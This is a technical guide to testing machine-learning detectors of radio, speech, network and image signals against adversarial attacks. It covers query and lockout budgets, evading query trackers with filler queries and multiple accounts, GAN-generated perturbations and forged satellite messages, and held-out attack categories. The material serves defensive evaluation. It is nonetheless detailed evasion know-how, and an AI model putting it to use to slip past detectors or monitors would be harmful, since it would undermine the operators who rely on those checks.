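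The team also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original version needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The new version needed 311, but the detector flagged only 79. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta's published rules do, the attacker needs 25 accounts for the original version and 12 for the new one.

An attack that counts only flagged queries can still be impractical because it makes too many unflagged ones. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) consider an attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. If a platform suspends an account after ten violations, the attacker loses ten accounts to the flagged queries. If the platform also limits each account to 2,400 posts per day, the attacker needs about 400 accounts to make the unflagged queries in a day.

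In their framework, a flagged query counts as much as c unflagged ones, so the search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the silent end instead of halfway. If c is nine, that point is a tenth of the way. To estimate a direction, the attack makes its random changes from a point further inside the silent region, so fewer raise alarms, and gives the rarer alarms more weight.

Salmani and colleagues compared attacks on image classifiers, giving each the same total query budget but counting some queries more heavily than others. When the heavier queries counted 100 or 1,000 times as much, the new direction estimate alone reduced the median perturbation by 27% to 50%. When they counted twice as much, the full method usually helped much less, and on one network it reduced HopSkipJump's perturbation by only 5%.

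These results come from images, so the size of the savings may not carry over to signals. They still show why a tester shouldn't rely on standard HopSkipJump alone under a strict limit on alarms, since the detector may look robust because the attack used up the limit inefficiently.

### Deriving the two budgets

Suppose the detector's operator locks an account after five flagged queries. An attack that takes 10,000 queries, half of them flagged, would then require 1,000 accounts. A score-based attack that also takes 10,000 queries, nearly all of them flagged, would require about 2,000. The total number of queries is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to whether anyone could carry out an attack.

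The tester can work in the other direction and derive the budgets from the attacker's resources:

1. Estimate how many accounts, devices or sites the attacker can use.
2. Multiply that number by the flagged queries each one allows before a lockout, to get the flagged budget.
3. Multiply the rate limit by the number of accounts and the time available, to get a limit on total queries.
4. Work out how many queries the attacker's money would buy after paying for the accounts.
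5. Use the lower of the two limits on total queries, and subtract the flagged budget to get the unflagged budget.

An invented attacker with $500 might face these limits:

| Constraint | Entry | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout | 20 accounts, five flags each | 100 flagged queries |
| Rate and time | 200 queries per account per day for 10 days | 40,000 queries in total |
| Money | $10 per account and 1 cent per query | 30,000 queries in total |

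The budgets are 100 flagged and 29,900 unflagged queries. With 40 accounts, the attacker could afford 200 flagged queries but only 10,000 queries in total, so the tester should try more than one way of dividing the money between accounts and queries.

The tester also needs to check when the lockout counter resets. If it resets every day, the attacker can stop at four flags per account per day and make about 800 flagged queries in ten days without losing an account. If the accounts share a payment card or network address, a single lockout might close all 20.

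At a physical site, an attacker's budget may be a single flagged query, because an alarm could lead to an arrest. Eykholt and colleagues argue that even online, a few hundred flagged queries would be plenty to alert the defenders.

The attack program should count total queries and flagged queries, and stop when either budget runs out. Queries used for restarts, tuning on the target, finding a starting point that doesn't trigger the detector, and labeling training data for a surrogate model all count. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately so that readers can weight the two kinds themselves.

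### Plotting success against queries

A success curve shows the share of attacked signals that escape detection within a given number of queries. The tester should plot one curve against flagged queries and another against total queries, and enforce the limits on both in every run. A decision-based attack starts from a signal that the detector does not flag, so it succeeds only when it brings that signal within the perturbation budget of the original and the result would still do harm.

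Suppose ten runs each have a limit of 100 flagged queries. Six succeed, after 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 flagged queries, and four reach the limit without success. The curve is at 40% after 50 flagged queries and 60% after 100.

The median has to include the four unsuccessful runs. The median of the successful runs alone is 35 flagged queries, but the median of all ten is 75. If more than half the runs fail, the tester should report the median as "more than 100". If a run stops because of a software fault, the tester should repeat it instead of counting it as unsuccessful.

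Guo and colleagues prefer medians to averages because a few very long runs can dominate an average. But a median can hide failures. In their harder test, where the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, the attack using low-frequency waves needed a median of 4,854 queries, and the attack using single pixels needed 7,038. The low-frequency attack still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel attack succeeded on all of them. Which attack is better therefore depends on the query budget, and seeing this requires the curve of success rate against number of queries.

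### Budgets per signal and per campaign

A success curve describes an attack on one signal, but lockouts and costs usually apply to the attacker's whole campaign. If the attacker above has 100 flagged queries in total, using them all on one signal gives an average of 0.6 successes. If any of ten different signals would serve the purpose, using ten flagged queries on each gives an average of one success, because 10% of signals evade detection within ten flagged queries. An attacker who needs all ten signals to get through is much less likely to succeed.

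If a perturbation that hides one radio transmission also hides others, the attacker can reuse it without another search. The tester should try each successful perturbation on other harmful signals without further tuning and count how many escape detection.

The threat model should state how many signals the attacker has, how many must get through, and whether the budgets apply to each signal separately or to all of them together. A test that allows 100 flagged queries for each of 500 signals uses up to 50,000 in total. This is a sound way to measure a per-signal curve, but it doesn't represent an attacker who can make only 100 flagged queries across all signals.

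### Detectors that remember past queries

Many query attacks submit long runs of similar signals. A query tracker stores a compact fingerprint of each recent query and raises an alarm when a new query's fingerprint matches a stored one. It doesn't have to classify either signal as harmful or harmless.

Eykholt and colleagues tested a tracker called Blacklight with a memory of 50 queries. Without the tracker, Square Attack fooled an image classifier in all 100 runs, after an average of 72 queries. With it, the attack succeeded in 13 runs, and the tracker detected the other 87 after an average of 22 queries.

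They then let the attacker insert unrelated harmless images between rounds of the attack, to push earlier queries out of the memory. With 35 rounds of this filler, the number of successes rose to 23. They say success approaches 100% with more filler, although their published table stops at 35 rounds. The attacker has to guess how long the memory is, because too little filler leads to detection and too much wastes queries.

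An adaptive test of a query tracker should include these steps:

- Run the ordinary attack with the tracker switched on, and count every match as a flagged query.
- Insert harmless signals between attack queries, in amounts from zero to more than the memory holds, and charge them to the unflagged budget.
- Spread the queries over several accounts, to find out whether each account has its own memory.
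- Shift the signals in time, change their volume or take larger steps, in case the fingerprints no longer match.
- Run ordinary traffic through the tracker and count false matches.

An attacker can defeat a tracker by sending filler queries, but may not be able to afford enough of them. If the tracker remembers the last 50 queries, an attack with 1,000 queries needs about 50,000 filler queries to clear its memory each time, which is more than the attacker with $500 can buy. But if each account has a separate memory, spreading the attack over 20 accounts removes much of that cost.

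A memory shared by all users closes that gap but could produce more false matches. Eykholt and colleagues found none among 4,890 recordings of voice commands or in two large sets of photographs. But those recordings and photographs were separate, while a machine running at constant speed may send almost the same vibration signal every second. A tracker for industrial sensors therefore needs its own false-match test.

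### When the attacker sees no response

Some detectors give outsiders no answer. Before leaving out query attacks for this reason, the tester should check whether messages, logs or delays accidentally reveal anything about the detector's output. Eykholt and colleagues describe researchers who found that Proofpoint, an email security company, was attaching its model's outputs to the headers of scanned emails. The researchers sent many emails, used the outputs to train a surrogate model, and attacked the surrogate instead.

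Indirect responses may be too slow for an attacker to use. If the attacker has to wait ten minutes after each query to see whether anyone reacts, 1,000 queries take almost seven days without a break. The tester can justify leaving out this family of attacks by recording the possible responses, how long each takes, and how many queries would fit into the time available.

The tester may still want to run a query attack as a stress test, with access to the alarm output that real attackers can't see. This checks for masked gradients and shows how much protection the operator would lose if that output leaked. The result needs a label such as "stress test: attacker sees every alarm; no lockout; 10,000 queries per signal". It belongs in a separate row from the results for the stated threat model, because the attacker in that model could not run this attack.

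## Generator attacks: testing with trained generative models

A query attack starts a new search for each signal. In a generator attack, the attacker trains a generative model in advance, and the model then produces each attack in a single pass.

The term "generator attack" covers two kinds of model. A perturbation generator reads an existing signal and outputs a change to add to it. A signal generator produces a whole signal meant to pass as genuine, such as a cloned voice or a forged radio message. A tester can apply the same perturbation budget to a perturbation generator as to PGD, but a wholly synthetic signal has no original to measure a change from, so the tester has to check separately that the signal does what the attacker needs.

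### How a perturbation generator learns

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a perturbation generator called AdvGAN. Baluja and Fischer had trained a network to output adversarial images the year before. AdvGAN adds a second network to make the altered images look realistic, an idea taken from generative adversarial networks (GANs).

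Training involves three networks. The generator G reads a signal x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The discriminator D sees both original and altered signals and learns to tell them apart. The target scores the altered signal x + G(x). The generator learns to minimise

L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge,

where α and β set the weights of the second and third terms. Each term is an average over the training signals:

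- L_adv falls as the target moves towards the wrong answer. For a detector, the tester can use the raw score s(x + G(x)).
- L_GAN is log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))), where D gives the probability that a signal is an original. The discriminator tries to raise this term, and the generator lowers it by making altered signals look like originals.
- L_hinge is max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c). It stays at zero until the perturbation's size exceeds c.

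On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator's term, under the same limit on the change to each pixel.

The hinge term penalizes large perturbations but does not prevent them. Suppose c is 4, β is 0.5 and a perturbation has a size of 5. The excess adds 0.5 to the loss, so the total loss still falls if the larger perturbation lowers the other terms by more than 0.5. The tester should therefore scale or clip every output to the budget before scoring it.

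Xiao and colleagues draw the discriminator's examples from the original image's class. For a signal detector, the examples should be real harmful signals, because a discriminator given only harmless ones would train the generator to remove whatever makes the signal harmful.

A later variant, *AdvGAN++* (2019), makes use of features from a network's inner layers and claims higher success rates than AdvGAN.

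### Expensive training, cheap attacks

Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial images in under a hundredth of a second. A one-step gradient attack took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that optimised each image separately took more than three hours. AdvGAN's time excludes training the generator.

If training takes a million passes through the detector and PGD takes 1,000 passes per signal, the generator takes less computation than PGD only after about 1,000 signals, so a tester with 500 signals would save nothing. The reason to include a perturbation generator is that some attackers need thousands of altered signals, or need each one within milliseconds.

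A generator also uses one set of weights for every signal, while PGD attacks each signal separately. The generator can still be the stronger attack. On a published digit classifier trained to resist attacks, accuracy was about 94% under PGD and 89% under AdvGAN. Neither attack can replace the other, so a white-box test should include both if the budget allows.

A universal perturbation takes even less computation, because the attacker computes one fixed waveform and adds it to every signal. Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) computed one in *SATversary* to jam a system that authenticates satellite transmitters by small flaws in their hardware. They optimised it by gradient descent on up to 100 messages, with full knowledge of the model, and tested it on new ones. The waveform made the system reject half of the legitimate messages with between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the satellite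 signal's power. In earlier work, ordinary noise needed about half of the signal's power to do the same.

An attacker who alters their own transmission knows what they are about to send, so they can use a generator that fits the perturbation to that signal. An attacker who jams someone else's transmission usually can't read the signal before altering it, so a fixed waveform is the practical choice.

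### Training without the detector's parameters

AdvGAN normally needs the target's gradients during training. Xiao and colleagues also trained it against image classifiers that they could only query, by building a copy of the target from its outputs. In static distillation, they trained the copy once, on ordinary images. In dynamic distillation, they repeated two steps:

1. Train the generator against the current copy.
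2. Submit the generated images to the target, and retrain the copy on the responses.

| Target | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Digit model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Digit model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Digit model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet, small photographs | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet, small photographs | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The table gives attack success rates. Static distillation succeeded most often against model C, whose architecture the copy shared. Against model A and the two photograph classifiers, most of the success came from querying the target with generated images, so a tester who doesn't count the queries made during training can greatly underestimate how much access to the target the attack needs.

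The attacker in the previous section could make at most 100 flagged queries and 29,900 unflagged ones. Dynamic distillation with 1,000 signals and 20 rounds makes 20,000 queries, which is within the total of 30,000. But if even 1% of them raise alarms, 200 queries are flagged, twice the limit. The real share would probably be much higher, because a detector catches most of what an untrained generator produces.

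Success rates were also low against models with defences that the generator had not been trained against. Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN on an undefended model and tried its images on versions hardened by adversarial training, where the attack succeeded between 6% and 29% of the time. This tested an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. An adaptive test requires retraining the generator against the finished detector.

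### Forged radio messages

Smailes and colleagues also used a GAN to forge messages from the Iridium satellite network. Their target, SatIQ, compares the header of each message with a stored example from the same transmitter and rejects the message if the two differ too much. An attacker can record a genuine header and replay it, but the attacker's radio adds flaws that may reveal the forgery. The generator alters the header before transmission to cancel those flaws.

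During training, every generated header passed through real hardware. One software-defined radio sent it, a channel emulator added fading and echoes, and a second radio received it. The generator was trained against its own discriminator, and this training did not require SatIQ.

The table gives the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts forgeries at the same rate as it rejects genuine messages. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

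| Channel | Plain replay | Replay altered by the GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Cable, no emulator | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Rural, clear line of sight | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Dense city, no line of sight | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The GAN made a large difference only on the rural channel. In the city, fading overwhelmed its corrections, and over the cable, plain replay already worked well. A tester who reported only the GAN's 41.9% over the cable would credit the generator for an attack that works without it. Every generator test therefore needs a baseline such as plain replay.

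The rural result barely changed when the team swapped in other radios of the same type. An attacker could therefore train one model and use it with several transmitters.

The trained discriminator was also a good detector. On the city channel, it separated genuine messages from replayed ones with an EER of 0.4%, even with the swapped radios. But a discriminator is trained against its own generator, so testing it fairly as a defence requires a new generator trained to evade it.

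### Synthetic speech in ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public contests for systems that distinguish genuine speech from synthetic speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the fifth contest. The contest's main evaluation set held 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fake ones made with 16 attacks, none of which appeared in the training data.

| Detector | Data allowed | EER |
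|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 (baseline) | Contest data only | 36.0% |
| AASIST (baseline) | Contest data only | 29.1% |
| Best entry | Contest data only | 8.6% |
| Best entry | Outside data and pretrained models | 2.6% |

Both baselines had done well on earlier ASVspoof data. Most of the strongest entries in the last category used networks pretrained on large speech datasets.

Even an EER of 2.6% means accepting about 14,000 of the fake recordings, and the average can hide a serious weakness. If the 16 attacks were equally common, a detector with this average could miss 41% of the recordings from one attack and none from the others. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) found in the *ASVspoof 5* evaluation paper that performance fell under adversarial attacks and on audio compressed by a neural network.

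An EER also assumes the best possible choice of threshold. The contest had a fixed threshold too, about −0.64, for scores calibrated as log-likelihood ratios, which compare how well "genuine" and "fake" explain a recording. In ASVspoof, a high score means genuine speech. The entry with the 2.6% EER gave scores between 0 and 1, so it accepted every fake at the fixed threshold, and a team that installed it with that setting would have had no protection. The contest didn't require calibrated scores, and rescaling them can fix the problem without retraining the detector.

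ASVspoof papers reverse the terms, using "miss" for a genuine recording that the detector rejects and "false alarm" for a fake that it accepts.

### Off-the-shelf and tuned generators

An off-the-shelf speech generator is built to produce natural speech, and its developers may never have considered a detector. Testing with it shows whether the detector recognises that generator's output. To tune a generator, an attacker also uses the detector's responses. The attacker can pass gradients back through the detector into the generator, or simply try different settings and keep those that give better scores.

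ASVspoof 5 includes attacks from both tuned and untuned generators. Two attacks used public voice-cloning models, YourTTS and XTTS, as their developers had trained them. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) describe in the *ASVspoof 5* database paper how contributors could tune many of the others on surrogate detectors. In each round, a contributor could generate up to 500 recordings, submit them to an online platform and adjust the generator according to the error rates. The organisers say they can't reliably estimate how much tuning each attack received. The contest's overall error rates therefore can't show how much tuning helps an attacker.

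Seven of the 16 attacks add an adversarial filter to speech that is already fake. The Malafide filter targets a fake-speech detector, and Malacopula targets a speaker-verification system, which checks a speaker's identity. The organisers trained the filters using the gradients of particular models, such as AASIST for Malafide, so for most of the entries these were transfer attacks. An attacker who tuned a generator on the best entry might do much better.

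Some of the filtered attacks also appear unfiltered in the same evaluation set. One voice-conversion attack was the least effective at fooling the organisers' speaker-verification system, but posed a greater threat with Malacopula added. This design is useful to copy because both versions use the same generator, so the tester can attribute the difference to the filter.

The contest is an imperfect guide to real attacks. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that some attack methods are partly undisclosed, which makes results harder to reproduce, and that crowdsourcing makes the labels less certain. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Deepfake Voice Detection* that current data sets and methods have produced detectors that fail to generalise to real use.

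### Designing the test

**Separate signals.** The tester needs one set of signals to train the generator, another to choose its settings and a third for the final test. The sets should not share speakers, devices or recording sessions. ASVspoof 5 divides its source recordings into seven groups with no speakers in common, so that no generator, surrogate or contest entry is trained on speakers from the final test.

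A voice generator also needs recordings of the victim. ASVspoof 5 used three amounts: up to 30 seconds from the same session as the victim's enrolment recording, about 30 seconds from other sessions, and about 20 minutes from several sources. The threat model should specify how much speech the attacker has, because a result obtained with 20 minutes may not apply to an attacker who has one voicemail.

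**Identical processing.** Generated signals often differ from genuine ones in ways unrelated to how convincing they are. Detectors could exploit such differences in some earlier ASVspoof databases, so the organisers of the fifth edition evened out peak volume, recording length and the silence at each end. A tester should also send genuine and generated signals through the same filters, compression and channel, because otherwise the detector may score well by recognising the file format.

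**Candidates per attempt.** A generator can produce many versions of the same attack from different random numbers, so the tester must set how many the attacker generates and how many they submit. An attacker can generate 100 versions, rank them on a surrogate and submit only the best, which takes one query to the target. This attack is stronger than submitting a version at random, so it belongs in its own row in the results.

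| Row | How the attacker prepares the signal | What to report with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain replay, or the unaltered harmful signal | Number submitted |
| Off-the-shelf | Public generator with its default settings | Generator version, number submitted |
| Selected | Same generator, best candidate on a surrogate | Also the candidates per submission |
| Tuned on surrogates | Training or settings guided by substitute detectors | Also the surrogates and training rounds |
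| Tuned by queries | Training or settings guided by the target's responses | Also flagged and unflagged training queries |
| Tuned with gradients | Training through the target itself | Also training passes; label as white-box |

The tester should report the total number of training queries, not only the average per signal. An attacker who makes 20,000 training queries and then sends 1,000 signals averages 20 queries per signal, but must make all 20,000 before the generator is ready.

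### Checking that generated signals still work

An attack succeeds only if the altered signal is still harmful, but a generator can often lower a detector's score most easily by making the signal harmless. For instance, a generator that alters heart traces might remove the dangerous rhythm.

Suppose a perturbation generator alters 1,000 harmful signals, all of which the detector caught before the attack. These results are invented:

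| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still harmful | 580 | 120 | 700 |
| No longer harmful | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| All | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Without a validity check, the attack success rate is 400/1,000, or 40%. But only 120 signals both escaped detection and could still do harm, so the true rate is 12%.

If the same counts came from a generator of whole signals, the tester would instead report the detection rate, which is 580 of the 700 harmful signals, or 83%. Including the invalid signals would lower it to 60%. An attacker who can recognise invalid signals won't submit them, so their chance of success per submission is 120/700, or 17%.

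Invalid signals can also lead the tester to choose the wrong generator. Suppose an early version gets 20% of its signals past the detector and nearly all of them still work, while a later version gets 60% past but only one in ten of those works. The later version has three times the raw success rate, but its valid success rate is 6%, against almost 20% for the early one. A tester who keeps the version with the highest raw rate will underestimate the threat. The tester therefore needs to check validity when choosing the generator's settings, as well as in the final test.

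#### Who or what should judge

The right way to check a generated signal depends on what the attacker needs it to do. A physical model can show whether an altered radar signal still creates a false target, as in the simulations by Xing and colleagues. For a forged satellite message, the receiver's ordinary decoder can provide a second check, because a forgery that nobody can decode is useless. For heart traces, cardiologists who don't know which traces the generator has altered can judge whether the rhythm still needs treatment.

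The judge must not have been used to train the generator, or the generator may have learned to fool it as well. Even a separate judge can be too similar to one that was used. ASVspoof 5 used different speaker-verification systems to tune the attacks and to measure their threat, but both contained the same type of speaker-encoding network. A tester could add a verifier with a different architecture.

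A realistic example is not necessarily a valid one. Xiao and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of original and altered photographs and asked only which looked more realistic. The participants picked the altered one 49.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. An altered heart trace could pass the same test even if it now showed a healthy heart.

When an attacker aims to deceive people, listeners are the natural judges, but they also often mistake genuine speech for fake. ValidSoft, a company that sells voice detectors, cites a 2026 study by Müller and Choong in which listeners correctly identified 71.2% of fake recordings but only 64.1% of real ones. The figure for real recordings was 72.7% in 2021. If a test accepted a cloned voice as valid only when a listener called it real, more than a third of genuine recordings would fail it.

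Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, argues that voice cloning has crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". The figures that ValidSoft cites are less extreme. Listeners averaged about 68% over the two kinds of recording, where guessing would average 50%. Either way, it is better to check validity by asking about what the attack depends on, such as whether the listener can understand the words and recognises the speaker, than by asking "Is this fake?"

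Judges should see generated signals, genuine ones and unaltered harmful ones mixed in random order. The unaltered harmful signals show how strict the judges are. If cardiologists say that only 80% of the original dangerous traces need treatment, and that 76% of the altered ones do, the generator has done little damage to the rhythm.

Expert judgement is expensive, so the tester may have to ask experts to judge only a random sample of the signals. In the example above, they could judge 100 of the 400 signals that escaped. If 30 of those are valid, the tester would estimate that 120 of the 400 are valid. To calculate a detection rate, the tester also needs the experts to judge a random sample of the flagged signals, because some of those may be invalid too.

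## Holding out attack categories to stand in for zero-day attacks

Most attacks in the previous sections disguise a kind of harmful signal that the detector was trained on. A detector can also receive kinds that its training data didn't contain. Testers can't collect attacks that nobody has invented yet, so they remove a known category from the training data, retrain the detector and measure how much of that category it detects.

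### Two meanings of "zero-day"

In computer security, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the product's makers don't yet know about, which leaves them zero days to fix it. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely, some for a new perturbation of a known attack and others for an attack category absent from the detector's training and tuning data.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) uses "zero-day" for new perturbations. AEGIS detects tampered images, and one of its components trained on five kinds of attack, including PGD and geometric changes. The "zero-day" test combined PGD with random rotation and scaling. The combination was new, but that component had already trained on both parts of it. The AUROC was 86.5%, compared with an average of 91.8% for the five known attacks.

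A perturbation test measures whether a detector still recognises a known attack after it has been changed. Suppose an intrusion detector has learned from flooding attacks that send 5,000 packets per second, and it raises an alarm above 1,000. If the perturbation budget lets an attacker reduce the rate by at most half, every perturbed flood still sends at least 2,500 packets per second, and the detector catches it. But it would miss an attacker copying a database at 20 packets per second. The budget keeps every test signal close to a known attack, while a new category of attack can lie anywhere, including where the detector expects harmless signals.

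Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, planned to use perturbed and mixed attacks as a zero-day test set and held-out attack categories only as a check. Detectors whose performance barely changed under perturbation missed most of the traffic from some held-out categories, so the study became about this mismatch.

### Running a leave-one-category-out test

1. Define the attack categories by mechanism.
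2. Put near-variants of the same attack in the same group.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Take out one category and retrain the detector without it.
5. Reset the threshold using harmless signals only.
6. Measure the detection rate on the missing category and the false-positive rate on new harmless signals.
7. Put the category back, take out the next one, and continue until each has had a turn.
8. Repeat everything with several random seeds.

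Attacks share a mechanism if they work the same way, even if different programs made them. For a voice detector, replaying a recording, converting one voice into another and generating speech from text are three mechanisms, while ten text-to-speech programs are variants of one. The test can be too easy if the held-out category has a similar mechanism to one still in the training data. Zaro treated ordinary flooding attacks and distributed ones, which come from many computers at once, as separate categories. Every detector caught all the distributed floods without having trained on them, probably because the ordinary floods were still in the training data. A stricter test would also hold out both together.

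A near-variant of a held-out attack would put that attack back into training if it were filed under another category. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), a study of web attacks, groups attack strings that match after they are decoded, converted to lower case and stripped of punctuation. It uses the groups to calculate uncertainty, but a tester could also use them to assign categories. For recorded signals, the tester could group all versions of the same original recording.

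Exact duplicates can make up much of a data set. Zaro removed 384,746 of about 2.1 million network connections for this reason, or 18%.

Retraining has to cover everything the developers fit to data, including feature scaling, score calibration and the choice of when to stop training. The threshold should depend only on harmless signals because a real detector's operator has no examples of the new attack. Zaro set it at the 99th percentile of scores for harmless connections kept separate from the test.

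A threshold based on known attacks can give false assurance. Kisielewicz and colleagues studied fast models that forward suspicious web requests to a slower check. One of their rules should dismiss at most 5% of attacks if new attacks resemble the known ones. With ModernBERT, a small language model they trained to recognise attacks, the rule dismissed 1.2% of known attacks. When they left path-traversal attacks (which manipulate a file path to reach private files) out of training, the rule dismissed 65% of them.

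The tester should also run the same signals through a detector trained on the category. When Kisielewicz and colleagues let ModernBERT forward 5% of harmless requests, it forwarded 99.8% of path-traversal attacks after training on that category and 55.4% without that training, so the attacks were not inherently hard to detect.

### How a held-out category leaks back in

**Shared sessions and formats.** If a laboratory records all its attacks in one room and its harmless signals in another, the detector can learn to recognise the room. It will then appear to detect a held-out attack recorded in the attack room.

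Kisielewicz and colleagues found a similar problem in a public benchmark that sends every attack string in the same form of web request. A classifier that never read the attack strings could separate attacks from harmless requests perfectly. After the researchers inserted the strings into real browsing requests, the same classifier did no better than guessing.

They also made harmless copies of recent attacks by replacing the attack string with a legitimate value and leaving the rest of the request unchanged. A ModernBERT model trained on older attacks forwarded 99% of the recent attacks but also 89% of the harmless copies, so it had mostly learned to recognize requests from a scanning program. For a signal detector, the tester can make similar harmless examples by recording harmless signals with the same equipment, location and settings as the attacks.

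A random split can also put connections from one session in both training and test data. This doesn't leak a held-out category, since none of it is in training, but it can make the results for known attacks and harmless signals look better than they should. Zaro therefore also trained three detectors on the earliest 70% of each category and of the harmless traffic, and tested them on the rest. The false-positive rate rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, and one detector's detection rate for known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2%.

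A pretrained model may have already seen the held-out category during pretraining. Jev and Clef, two commercially hosted models that Kisielewicz and colleagues used without further training, forwarded at least 97.6% of every held-out category at the 5% limit. Their makers don't fully disclose the training data, and the attacks were public, so nobody can tell how much of this success came from earlier exposure. A tester who can't rule out exposure should label the result "held out of our training data; pretraining unknown".

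When developers see the results for a held-out category and change the detector in response, that category becomes tuning data. After several rounds, every category has influenced the detector's design, even if each one is still left out of training when the detector is tested on it.

A sealed set avoids this problem. At the start of the project, the tester sets aside at least one further category and keeps it out of all training, rotation and tuning. Someone outside the development team should hold the data. Before the set is opened, the developers freeze the detector and its threshold, and the tester writes down which results to report. The tester then runs the test once. If the developers change the detector because of the result, the tester needs a new sealed set for the next final test.

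The sealed set is also needed to test the exact detector that goes into service. Each turn of the rotation tests a detector retrained with one category missing, so the rotation evaluates the training method. The detector in service has usually trained on all of those categories, so only the sealed set can be used to test it on a category it has never seen.

Attacks that appear after a detector is finished can serve as a sealed test set. Kisielewicz and colleagues found nine attacks for web flaws published after Jev's release, and Jev forwarded all nine. With so few attacks, the true forwarding rate could be as low as 66%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. All nine also belonged to known classes of attack.

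### Comparing perturbed attacks with unseen categories

Zaro tested the same detectors on perturbed attacks and on held-out categories. The data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of network traffic recorded over five days. Each connection is described by 82 numbers, such as packet sizes and durations. The four detectors were two tree ensembles (random forest and XGBoost), a convolutional network (1D-CNN), and the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables of numbers. Zaro trained each detector with five random seeds and aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%.

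In the perturbation test, the attacker could change 42 features that depend at least partly on the attacker's computer, such as the size and timing of outgoing packets. The other 40, which include measurements of the victim's replies, stayed fixed. The main comparison allowed changes of up to 0.2 on a standardised logarithmic scale, enough to roughly double a typical feature. The attacks included PGD on the neural networks, transfer attacks, SimBA and a search designed for trees. The table gives the lowest detection rate under any of these attacks.

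| Detector | Known attacks, unaltered | Known attacks, perturbed | Held-out categories, average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% | 59.5 |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65.0 |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% | 71.8 |

The gap between the last two rates was positive for every detector and seed. Perturbation results were also a poor guide to choosing a detector. XGBoost withstood perturbation as well as the random forest did, but detected only about half as much of the unseen traffic.

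Whether detection is lower for perturbed attacks or for held-out categories depends on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.5, which lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about five, SimBA cut the 1D-CNN's detection rate to 18.7%, below its 25.8% rate on held-out categories. A tester therefore can't estimate zero-day detection by subtracting a fixed amount from the detection rate under perturbation.

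Zaro also made synthetic "new" attacks by mixing the features of two known categories. The detectors caught between 70.6% and 94.8% of these mixtures, again far more than they caught of the held-out categories in three of the four cases.

#### Results by category and by seed

| Held-out category | Test connections per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
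| Flooding | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed flooding | 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scans | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

Without distributed flooding, the averages fall to about 71%, 28%, 11% and 7%. The neural networks caught all the distributed floods after training on ordinary ones, but missed about 96% of the ordinary floods when the only floods in training were distributed. A tester therefore can't assume that similarity between two categories helps equally in both directions.

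The averaging method also affects the results. If every connection counts equally, the random forest's rate rises from 76% to 85% and XGBoost's from 40% to 70%, because the two flooding categories supply most of the test data. Averaging over categories avoids this but gives the 32 web attacks as much weight as 5,000 floods, so the full table is more informative than either average.

The results also varied greatly with the random seed, which determined the data split, the training sample and the model's starting state. The FT-Transformer detected 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest detected 81% to 85% of unseen port scans with two seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three.

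Kisielewicz and colleagues saw similar variation in ModernBERT, which forwarded between 50% and 81% of held-out path-traversal attacks across ten training runs on the same data. Every run forwarded at least 98.4% of the known attacks, so tests on known attacks did not reveal this variation. A tester should report the result for each seed, because the average may not be close to the result of any single run.

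#### Checking the perturbation results

The tree ensembles' high scores could have meant that the attacks were too weak, so Zaro used an exact solver on up to 200 connections per category and seed. At a budget of 0.2, the solver proved that no permitted change could evade the random forest for at least 99.8% of the connections, and the figure for XGBoost rounded to 100.0%. At 0.5, the rates were at least 98.8% for the random forest and at least 99.3% for XGBoost. The trees may rely on features that the attacker can't change, but Zaro didn't verify this.

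The altered features also contradicted one another, which may have been a problem. Zaro checked eight arithmetic rules, one of which is that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Unaltered connections always obeyed the rules. On average across the rules, 74% to 93% of altered connections broke a given rule, depending on the attack and budget.

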